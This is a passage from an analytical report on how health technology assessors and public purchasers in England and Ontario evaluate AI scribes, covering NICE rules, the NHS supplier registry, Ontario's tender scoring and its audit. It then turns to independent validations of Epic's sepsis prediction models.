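A buyer who sees "recommended by NICE" on a vendor's slide should therefore check which kind of recommendation it was. According to Lovell and colleagues, 19 of the first 21 early assessments led to a recommendation for further evidence generation, and none obliged the NHS to pay for the product. In its draft methods, NICE also advises buyers to consider, when negotiating contract length, that a conditional recommendation may change. A five-year licence for a product that NICE will reconsider in three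 years is a poor bargain unless the hospital can leave early.

### Canada's experience

Canada's Drug Agency has also assessed AI software. Its review of RapidAI, which helps clinicians detect strokes on brain scans, shows how little reviewers can conclude when studies are missing. Young, Lachance and colleagues describe the review in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Health Technologies*. The evidence suggested that RapidAI could shorten the wait for a radiology report by a clinically important amount, but its effects on other clinical outcomes were very uncertain, and the reviewers found no relevant economic evaluations.

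The agency's expert panel made no recommendation for or against new installations, and advised hospitals that already had the product to collect evidence on its value. That was honest, but not much use to a hospital deciding whether to buy. As with scribes, researchers could measure how much faster the work went, but not whether patients were better off.

Canada's Drug Agency has covered documentation tools only in its 2025 Watch List. Notetaking appears first, but the list is not ranked. The agency chose the items by consensus at a workshop in November 2024, where one view was that notetaking may be a safer place to start with AI than diagnosis or treatment. It called for research weighing the time savings against the risks of errors and bias. The list contains no economic model and no recommendation on any notetaking tool.

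### Has anyone assessed a documentation tool?

There appears to be no full HTA of a documentation tool as of late 2026, though an agency may have published one that attracted little notice. Of the 33 NICE evaluations that Harmala and colleagues sorted by purpose, 17 were of products for treatment and 16 were of products for diagnosis or monitoring, so none was of a scribe. *Decoding the Future* (2025), another conference abstract, describes HTA bodies' engagement with AI in the European Union as fragmented but growing.

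The closest thing to a health technology assessment in England is a rapid evaluation of ambient voice technology in the NHS. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) introduced its first findings in February. An assessor starting now would have limited material. In March 2026, University of Edinburgh researchers searched three databases for work on how health services implement ambient scribes and ended up with 27 articles, 13 of them empirical (Medical Economics, 2026).

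NICE's rules for choosing topics explain most of the gap. Its evidence standards framework sorts digital products into tiers by function. NICE defines tier A as software "intended to release costs or staff time, or to improve efficiency" that is unlikely to have directly measurable health outcomes. Tier C includes products that diagnose or treat. The draft topic manual that went to NICE's board in March 2026 normally excludes tier A and B products, as the previous version did. A scribe sold to cut paperwork seems to belong in tier A.

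A second rule also excludes most scribes. NICE considers digital products only if they have regulatory approval, which usually means approval as a medical device. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises is generally not a device in Great Britain, so it has no such approval. Under the two rules, the same scribe could become eligible for a NICE assessment if its vendor claimed that it guides diagnosis, but not if the vendor claimed only that it saves typing.

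When NICE assesses several products together, only one of them needs approval, and NICE can make exceptions to support government policy or another organisation's decision. Tools that suggest diagnoses or treatments (level 4) can qualify in the ordinary way, but the scribes and chart summaries that hospitals are buying in large numbers mostly don't qualify.

### Why the method fits these tools badly

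Scribes would be hard to assess even if they were eligible. The ICER divides the extra cost by the gain in health, and for a scribe that gain is tiny or unknown. Suppose a clinic spends an extra £2,000 on a scribe over 1,000 consultations. If better notes gave those patients 0.1 QALYs in total, or about five weeks of full health, the scribe would cost £20,000 per QALY. At 0.05 QALYs it would cost £40,000. If omissions did slightly more harm than the better notes did good, patients would be worse off overall, at extra cost to the clinic. No affordable trial could tell these cases apart, so the ICER would mostly reflect the modeller's guess.

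Linked evidence doesn't fix the calculation for a scribe. The heart software's test result leads to a treatment whose effects researchers have studied, but the effect of a note depends on whoever reads it next. When the scribe in the knee clinic left out the patient's black stools, the harm depended on whether the next doctor asked again, whether the patient mentioned them again, and whether a blood test happened to show anaemia. There is little research on any of these steps. Hill and colleagues warn that technical accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to real-world impact. They want assessors to evaluate the clinician and the software together, which makes sense for a scribe because the same product is safer with a doctor who reads the drafts.

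Cost comparison avoids the division but has two requirements. Someone has to show that patients do at least as well with the tool, which means showing that its notes are no worse. The tool also has to reduce costs or the use of resources such as staff. A doctor who finishes at six instead of seven has gained something valuable, but the hospital's pay bill may not change. Hill and colleagues make the same point about AI generally, that productivity gains may not turn into savings. NICE's draft methods let assessors describe benefits left out of the calculations and let the committee take them into account, so the method could probably cover a tool that mainly helps staff. Committees might reasonably differ on how much weight to give those benefits.

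Set-up costs are also a problem. Lovell and colleagues point out that hospitals must pay for training, connection to existing IT systems and long-term maintenance, and are unlikely to get much of that money back if they stop using the product. They add that NICE's methods include no guidance on how to quantify these costs.

The hardest problem is that the product changes while assessors are studying it. Hill and colleagues' main example is an AI "copilot" that helps with documentation inside the patient record. A vendor can update the language model, its instructions, the data it draws on or its safety controls, sometimes without labelling the result as a new version. Scoping and assessment alone take roughly five to nine months under NICE's standard timings. Oracle's scribe changed substantially in both February and March 2026, so assessors who began in January would have been studying an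 outdated product by spring.

NICE's draft methods offer a partial solution for products that are updated often. They suggest that assessors calculate a switching value, the level of performance at which their conclusion would change, so that guidance can state what later versions must maintain. The invented heart software found ten extra cases per 1,000 patients. If an update cut that to seven, the ICER would be about £28,200, and at six it would be about £31,700. With a limit of £30,000, guidance could require the software to keep finding at least seven extra cases. For a scribe, the equivalent might be a maximum rate of serious omissions, but someone would first need to work out how omissions affect patients.

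Hill and colleagues would go further and tie each recommendation to a specific version, configuration and use, with a list of changes that trigger a new review, such as giving the software more autonomy or a new role in the patient's care. They rate this as moderately feasible, and plans for managing every update as a longer-term aim. NICE is not bound by their advice. Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that NICE often used to promise to review its technology appraisals after a set period, but relatively rarely did.

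### One national assessment or many local ones

The main arguments for a national assessment are that it would reduce duplicated work and supply expertise that hospitals lack. Hundreds of hospitals are each examining the same few dozen products with a small team that also has other work. A national body could assess many scribes side by side, as NICE has done with up to 14 technologies in one evaluation. It could also ask vendors for unpublished studies and employ people who understand speech recognition, statistics and health economics. Some of the evidence is already in NHS England's supplier registry, which holds what each listed supplier has submitted.

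The public may also want national oversight. In a dialogue held in March 2026, participants said national bodies should play a central role in assuring the safe use of AI scribes, including checks on the accuracy of their output, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds*. A healthcare AI company commissioned the exercise, so it is only modest evidence of public opinion.

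The obvious objection to national assessment is delay. Hospitals that wait for a verdict lose whatever benefit the tools bring in the meantime, and the product assessed may no longer exist when the verdict is published. Other hospitals will have signed contracts by then. The assessors may also conclude that they can't reach a judgment either way, as the Canadian panel did about stroke software.

Local variation is a more serious objection, because a faster process wouldn't remove it. Hill and colleagues argue that how well these systems perform depends on local data quality, infrastructure, staffing and training, so nobody should assume that a result from one site will hold at another. A scribe that works well in a quiet clinic may do badly in an emergency department where half the conversations go through an interpreter. A favourable national report could do harm if busy hospital reviewers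 took it as permission to skip their own tests. Some large hospitals have their own HTA units, which can assess a product for the place that will use it, but a small hospital can rarely afford one.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. One national team could measure how often a product invents or omits things in a standard set of recorded consultations, and could repeat the test cheaply after each major update. Each hospital would still need to check whether the product works with its own patients, microphones and record system. A full cost-per-QALY assessment of scribes would probably be slow and inconclusive, so the case for a national review is much stronger if the review is narrow.

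NICE's existing-use guidance comes close to this. It covers products already established in the NHS, aims to inform purchasing decisions, and can include an assessment of which features users prefer. Scribes are getting close to being established, but NICE would still have to relax its topic rules or make an exception to cover them. Until it does, the main national check on a scribe that isn't a device is NHS England's self-certified registry.

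## Choosing suppliers through national lists and scored tenders

NHS England opened its registry of scribe suppliers on 16 January 2026 with 19 names. It had 23 by late April, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026), and 30 by 8 October. That is still a long list, but the market is much larger. The preprint that looked for device claims reviewed roughly 120 scribe products.

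NHS England lists any supplier that files the required documents. Ontario, Canada, ran a scored tender in which evaluators gave each bidder points and approved those that reached a threshold. Either method gives a hospital a shortlist and saves it from asking every vendor for the same certificates. Any further value of a listing depends on what the central body checked.

### What suppliers send to the NHS registry

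NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice inviting suppliers to apply, sets out what they must send:

- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form, the NHS's standard check on the safety, security and data protection of digital products, with the certificates behind it
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as case studies or reports
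- a document on performance and monitoring, including the model's accuracy, limits and bias
- a recorded demonstration of each function, no more than three minutes long
- a form on how the product connects to patient record systems
- an indicative price list
- a signed declaration about what the product can do and how well it performs

An NHS purchasing team, the National Commercial and Procurement Hub, reviews each application within two weeks. It checks that every document is included, gives feedback on the videos and lets unsuccessful suppliers reapply. The process does not include running a consultation through the software.

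A check like this can catch a missing certificate but is much less likely to catch weak evidence. A vendor could submit a case study of one enthusiastic clinic, because the notice sets no minimum size and does not ask for an independent author. The vendor also chooses the conversation for each video and can record it as many times as it likes. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, the web page that names the 30 suppliers, states, "All assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation".

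The registry is not a purchasing framework either, meaning a set of already tendered agreements that lets hospitals order on set terms. A trust that picks a supplier from the registry still has to find a lawful way to buy from it, and the price on file is only a guide.

The registry is most useful as a source of supplier documents. An NHS organisation can ask the Hub for a supplier's file and read the supplier's written claims about accuracy, bias and monitoring. The hospital can then test those claims or write them into the contract. Suppliers are responsible for keeping their files current, so a buyer should check that the file describes the version on sale.

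A supplier's absence from the registry is harder to interpret. HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) shows Optum, which supplies the EMIS record system, among the original 19. Optum was not on the October list, and NHS England's page gives no reason. NHS England also invites EHR vendors to apply, so that buyers can compare built-in scribes with separate products, but the 30 listed suppliers include neither Epic nor Oracle. A trust that switches on either company's scribe has no registry file to consult, and this kind of purchase is also the most likely to escape other checks.

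The notice is also unclear about whether suppliers still need class I registration. NHS England reissued the notice on 29 July 2026 and removed registration from the list of what suppliers must demonstrate, but an opening paragraph still says they must have it. The updated guidance for hospitals says NHS England expects registration "as applicable", which is probably the version to go by.

A bigger problem is that a listing looks like approval. NHS England's launch press release, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), urged NHS organisations to use the registry. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* repeats an instruction to deploy the technology "at pace" and, further down the same page, says that NHS England does not endorse any supplier on the list. A hospital board under pressure to move quickly could easily act on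 the instruction without reading the disclaimer.

NHS England may not intend the registry to last in this form. When Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, announced it, he called it a "tactical response" to NHS use of scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* (2025). NHS England is now working on a national plan for "assured, standardised services", which would presumably involve more checking than the registry does.

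### How Ontario scored its bidders

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, designed its tender with the health ministry, Ontario Health (the agency that runs much of the health system) and OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the provincial medical association. The arrangement runs from April 2025 to April 2028. Hospitals and clinics can buy from an approved vendor or choose another product. At a June 2026 meeting reported in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), one participant said that scribes generally fall outside Canada's medical device rules. The tender was therefore probably the main outside check on many of these products.

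Most public knowledge of the tender comes from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published on 12 May. In the qualifying stage, vendors declared that they met a set of mandatory requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored the bids:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
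|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 11% | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, such as interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Outside security audit (SOC 2 report) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
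| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| **Total** | **530** | **100%** | **405** |

The auditor general rounded the percentages. Domestic presence, which included where the vendor had its headquarters, who owned it and whether it had worked in the province, counted for almost eight times as much as accurate notes. A vendor could earn 53 points just by accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes.

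To win approval, a bidder needed 371 points, or 70% of the maximum, with no minimum score on any single criterion. A bidder could score nothing for system security (63 points), accuracy (20) and bias controls (10) and still pass with 437 points if it got full marks for everything else. If it also submitted no security audit and no threat or privacy assessments, it would lose another 30 points and still pass with 407.

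No real bidder gets full marks everywhere else, so average scores are a fairer test. The average approved vendor scored 405. Without its 12 points for accuracy, it would have scored 393. Without its points for bias controls, the outside audit and the two assessments as well, it would have scored 377, still enough to pass. But it would have failed if it had lost 35 of its 136 points for domestic presence.

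A bidder that needs 70% of the points can lose any 30%, so it can ignore any criterion, or group of criteria, worth 30% or less in total. Raising the weight for accuracy from 4% to 20% would not by itself have stopped bidders from ignoring it.

### What pass marks would change

The table below applies two alternative tender rules to four invented bidders. The first requires at least half marks on system security, accuracy and bias controls, as well as 371 points overall. The second removes the points for domestic presence and requires 70% of the remaining 371 points, or 260.

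| Invented bidder | Actual rule | With pass marks | Without points for domestic presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved vendor | 405, approved | Approved | 269, approved |
| Same vendor, but zero for accuracy | 393, approved | Rejected | 257, rejected |
| Same vendor, but perfect notes and 80 points for domestic presence | 357, rejected | Rejected | 277, approved |
| Full marks, except zero for system security, accuracy and bias controls | 437, approved | Rejected | 278, approved |

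Pass marks exclude the two bidders that scored zero for accuracy. They don't help the vendor in the third row, which has perfect notes but weaker ties to Ontario and gets in only if the weights change. Changing the weights alone still lets in the bidder in the last row, which makes up for its zeros with high marks elsewhere. A buyer that wants to exclude unsafe products and choose the best of the others needs both reforms.

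Favouring local companies can be reasonable, because a vendor that has worked in the province may know its record systems and privacy law, and a government may want to support its own industry. But a headquarters in Toronto shouldn't offset a wrong prescription in the notes, as it can when the two scores are added together. Supply Ontario could have used domestic presence to choose between vendors that had already passed on safety.

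A pass mark is only as reliable as the test behind it. The Ontario test was very small, so a good product could have failed by bad luck and a poor one could have narrowly passed.

### What the tender's own test found

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a conversation between a health professional and a patient. The bidders ran the recordings through their own software, without evaluators watching, and sent back the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

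The auditor general read the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval, and all 20 had made errors:

- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- 9 invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and 6 did so in both.

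One of the inventions was the phrase "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. This is the same kind of error as "No history of stomach ulcer" in the knee clinic, but arguably more dangerous, because the next doctor could think someone had examined the patient.

Two notes per product can show that a scribe can record the wrong drug, which should have prompted more testing before approval, but they are far too few to estimate error rates or rank vendors. The setting was also easier than a clinic. The auditor general pointed out that vendors working out of sight could have processed a recording several times or altered the notes, though she did not report that any had. If some did submit the best of several attempts, errors in ordinary use at the time would have been more common than the test suggests.

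These errors counted for little in the marks. The 20 approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, or about 240 points in total. If Supply Ontario had set the pass mark for accuracy at 14, the same 70% it required overall, at least three of them would have failed, because 18 vendors would have needed at least 252 points between them to pass. Probably many more would have failed.

### Taking vendors at their word

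The auditor general found similar gaps in the paperwork. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five supplied neither a threat risk assessment nor a privacy impact assessment. The tender accepted three kinds of audit or certification: a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls over its data; certification to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security; or HITRUST certification.

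Vendors could win approval without the documents because the tender let bidders give a date by which they would provide them. That is hard to reconcile with *Tender-20123*, the page about the arrangement where Supply Ontario tells buyers that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A clinic reading that page would reasonably assume that every vendor on it, 29 by the agency's current count, had already passed an outside audit.

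When vendors did send a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. Evaluators also accepted vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Vendors had to describe their processes for addressing bias but didn't have to provide test results, so evaluators had no evidence of how well a scribe worked with different accents.

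The NHS registry is stricter than Ontario about certificates, because suppliers have to send them with their application and the Hub returns incomplete applications. It is weaker on checking notes, because NHS England leaves that entirely to hospitals, while Ontario had clinicians read some of them.

The auditor general held up England as an example because the NHS then required scribes to be registered as class I devices. She described this as an assessment of safety and compliance, but class I registration is based on the manufacturer's own declaration, so the English rule also relied on the vendor's word.

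### Replies to the audit

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. It said that the "combined weight between mandatory criteria and technical criteria is appropriate", meaning that vendors had to meet mandatory requirements as well as earn points. This is a weak answer because vendors had only declared that they met those requirements, and no one had verified it.

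The agency did agree to set pass marks in future AI tenders, the more important of the two changes for keeping unsafe products out. It will also require bias test results, and its current scribe contracts require annual SOC 2 reports. It will only "consider" live demonstrations, and it will discuss with vendors whether the software should make clinicians confirm that they have reviewed each note.

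Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had come up only in testing. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," he said, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. He added that scribes were saving doctors five to seven hours a week. He also said doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* (2026).

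Crawford is right that the audit contains no evidence about errors in real consultations. But the test was meant to decide which products doctors could buy through the province, and all 20 products in the auditor general's figures won approval. His point about doctors having the final say depends on how carefully they read the drafts, and the approved products did not have to make doctors confirm that they had read them.

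Other critics said the findings were out of date. Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that hallucinations in "2024-era scribes" were not news, and that every serious deployment assumes clinicians review the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, made much the same argument in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026).

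They are very probably right that current products make fewer mistakes, and nobody should use the figure of 12 wrong drugs out of 20 to describe scribes in late 2026. But the approvals rest on the same old test and last until 2028. If the results are too old to be held against a vendor, they can't justify its approval either. The auditor general's recommendations don't fully address this, because under them existing vendors would submit new security reports every year but not new notes.

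Falk also defended the programme as a whole, calling it a rare case of government leadership and warning that without formal governance, clinicians would quietly use consumer tools. This is a strong argument for having a list, even an imperfect one, because an approved vendor at least has a contract with terms on privacy and data. An Ontario hospital's 2024 privacy breach involved an unapproved transcription tool. But Falk's argument is a weak defence of how Supply Ontario scored the bids, since it could have improved the scoring and kept the list.

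In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes themselves, argue that the main fault was Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors said about themselves, without independent verification, rather than the hallucinations that made headlines. Doctors had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and secure data storage. Raza and Spithoff want the agency to fix this before it makes the far bigger purchase of a single electronic record system for all of the province's primary care.

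Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, reported for the Investigative Journalism Foundation that ADGScribe, a vendor on Supply Ontario's approved list, had testimonials on its website from doctors who appear not to exist. An evaluator could have looked up the names in a few minutes.

Raza and Spithoff's diagnosis explains the missing security audits better than it explains the wrong drugs in the tools' output. Accuracy was the one area where independent clinicians checked that output, and they found the errors, but the scoring made their findings almost irrelevant. Ontario would have needed both to verify more of the vendors' claims and to let poor results block an approval.

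### Running a better tender

A national programme can check products properly and still be workable. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation that promotes digital health, drew on the work behind Ontario's earlier list of approved scribes to build its own. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that an outside advisory group set the requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. Infoway then offered free one-year licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. Most regions let clinicians choose any vendor on the list, while Nova Scotia picked one for the whole province.

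A hospital can apply the same lessons when it runs its own tender among listed suppliers. It should ask for the documents and count any document promised for later as missing. To test the notes, it should choose the recordings, keep them secret until the day of the test, and have each vendor process them once while staff watch. The recordings should include accents, interruptions and at least one detail that is easy to miss, like the remark about black stools. The hospital should also write down which version of the product it tested, since NHS England expects contracts to let hospitals monitor performance again when the vendor updates the model.

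The hospital needs to put the pass marks in the tender documents before any bids arrive. Otherwise a department that already prefers one product will be tempted to argue for lowering the mark to whatever that product scored. The hospital also has to accept that every bidder might fail. If Ontario had demanded error-free notes in 2024, it would have approved none of the 20, so the hospital needs to specify which errors rule a product out and how many of the others it can tolerate.

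## Checking a vendor's accuracy claims, with sepsis alerts as the test case

Shortlisted vendors usually provide accuracy figures for their products. Few independent researchers have checked these figures for scribes, but several teams have checked them for sepsis alerts. Their results show how an honestly calculated figure can still mislead a buyer. The alert they studied most was a feature of Epic's EHR, and many hospitals now get their scribes as EHR features too.

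### How an alert works and how to describe its accuracy

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors can miss sepsis because its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses.

A sepsis alert is software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from information already in the EHR, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Epic's version recalculates the risk score every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, a warning appears when a doctor or nurse opens the patient's chart, and that person decides what to do.

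Researchers mostly describe the accuracy of these alerts with three figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis.
- **Area under the curve (AUC)** is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

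A hospital can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but staff then get more false alarms. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

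That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. It was an external validation, a test on patients and sites the developer had not used. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the threshold Michigan used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

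According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not done the tuning the model needs before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis cases, and it could not have changed the AUC.

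Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis, set off an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Finding them would have been a benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, so staff would have assessed about 38 patients for each of the 183.

The more important disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the problem in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said this trained the model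 to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a doctor's order could help raise the patient's score. An alert that follows the order gives the doctor no new information, but it can look like a correct prediction if the researcher dates the onset of sepsis after the order. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

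Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over definitions. But hospitals were buying the alert to find patients their staff had not yet recognised, and Epic's figure didn't measure that.

The alert has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 11 sites. In one group of nine hospitals the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, so a large cancer centre might get less from the alert than a small community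 hospital with the same software.

Patel and colleagues also pooled studies of Epic's other prediction tools. Its deterioration index had an AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Its end-of-life care index had an AUC of 0.76, compared with Epic's figure of 0.89. So vendors' figures are sometimes right, but a buyer can't tell which ones are right without an outside test.

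### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The main outside test is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026). It covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model before using it. To compare the sites fairly, it used the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

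| Health system | Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 35 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 18 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.0 |

Epic's claim held up much better this time. Results were above its claimed range at two sites, within it at one and just below it at Michigan. The new version also did better than the old one at every site. One likely reason is that Epic trained version 2 on a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues also used to test it. This widely used definition combines signs of suspected infection with a measured decline in organ function.

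Even so, the alert produces many false alarms. Out of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, the alert flags about 25 of these and misses 16. It also flags 17% of the 959 encounters without sepsis, or 163. Staff therefore have to assess 188 flagged encounters, of which only 25 (13%) involve sepsis.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, but its staff would see more false alarms for each true one than staff in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. To estimate how much work an alert will create, a hospital needs its own sepsis rate as well as the vendor's AUC.

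Alert thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan gave the same sensitivity as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more sepsis cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour of care unless the patient already had a blood count result, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With those cases included, there would be about 59 cases per 1,000 encounters instead of 41, and the alert would catch 25 of the 59, or about 42%.

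Wong and colleagues also can't say how the model performs without tuning, and they did not measure whether fewer patients died. The Sepsis-3 label depends partly on clinicians ordering cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, so some alerts could have helped create the cases they predicted. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

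Better evidence for version 2 doesn't help a hospital that still runs version 1. Epic reported that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. A buyer should check which version a study tested and which version the hospital would get.

### Why the same model can score 0.86 and 0.62

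The way researchers count alerts can change the result as much as the choice of hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Tufts had not tuned the model, and it ran silently, so clinicians never saw its scores.

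Tuttle and colleagues first counted each hospitalisation once, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then judged each hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

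Counting each hospitalisation once makes the model look better. If a patient develops sepsis on the fourth day, the method discards any false alarms from the first three. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, so the model has less time to flag them wrongly. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it.

The per-patient figure is still useful to a hospital choosing which patients to put on a watch list, because it reflects whether the model ever picks out the right people. The hour-by-hour figure is closer to what a nurse needs when deciding whether to act on a particular alert. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap with their tuned models, whose AUC was 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted each prediction over a 12-hour window. The drop to 0.62 may therefore be unusually large, but a vendor that quotes only the per-patient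 figure is probably leaving out a lower hour-by-hour one.

Measured accuracy also depends on the time window. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 in two Houston emergency departments. The PPV was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if the patient developed sepsis within six hours, and 31.4% for the same alerts when sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted. In half of the cases with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

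A hospital's own settings can also make an accurate model less useful. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for several hours to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and muting it can also silence the later, correct alert.

### A programme with better results

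COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, has better reported results. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 adults with sepsis, comparing those treated before and after the university's two emergency departments introduced the model. A later paper on the programme, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, reports a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis, or about 83 deaths for every 100 that would have occurred before.

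These hospitals differed from one that switches on a vendor's feature. The model's developers worked there and had trained it partly on the hospitals' own patients. The alert went to nurses as part of a wider effort to improve sepsis care. The hospitals also measured deaths, which matter more to a buyer than an AUC. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model can withhold a prediction and mark a patient as indeterminate when the data look unfamiliar or wrong, which reduces false alarms.

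The study design can't separate the effect of the software from the rest of the effort, including the nurses' training and the attention from management. Another hospital that installed COMPOSER without these might benefit much less. Sepsis deaths might also have fallen anyway between 2021 and 2023, particularly as the pandemic eased. In addition, the developers were evaluating their own product.

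Duke University Hospital took a similar approach with its own tool, Sepsis Watch. According to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a team from several professions designed how staff would use it, and the hospital ran a six-month pilot. Researchers later tested the model in four emergency departments at a different health system, a step that hundreds of hospitals skipped with Epic's first model.

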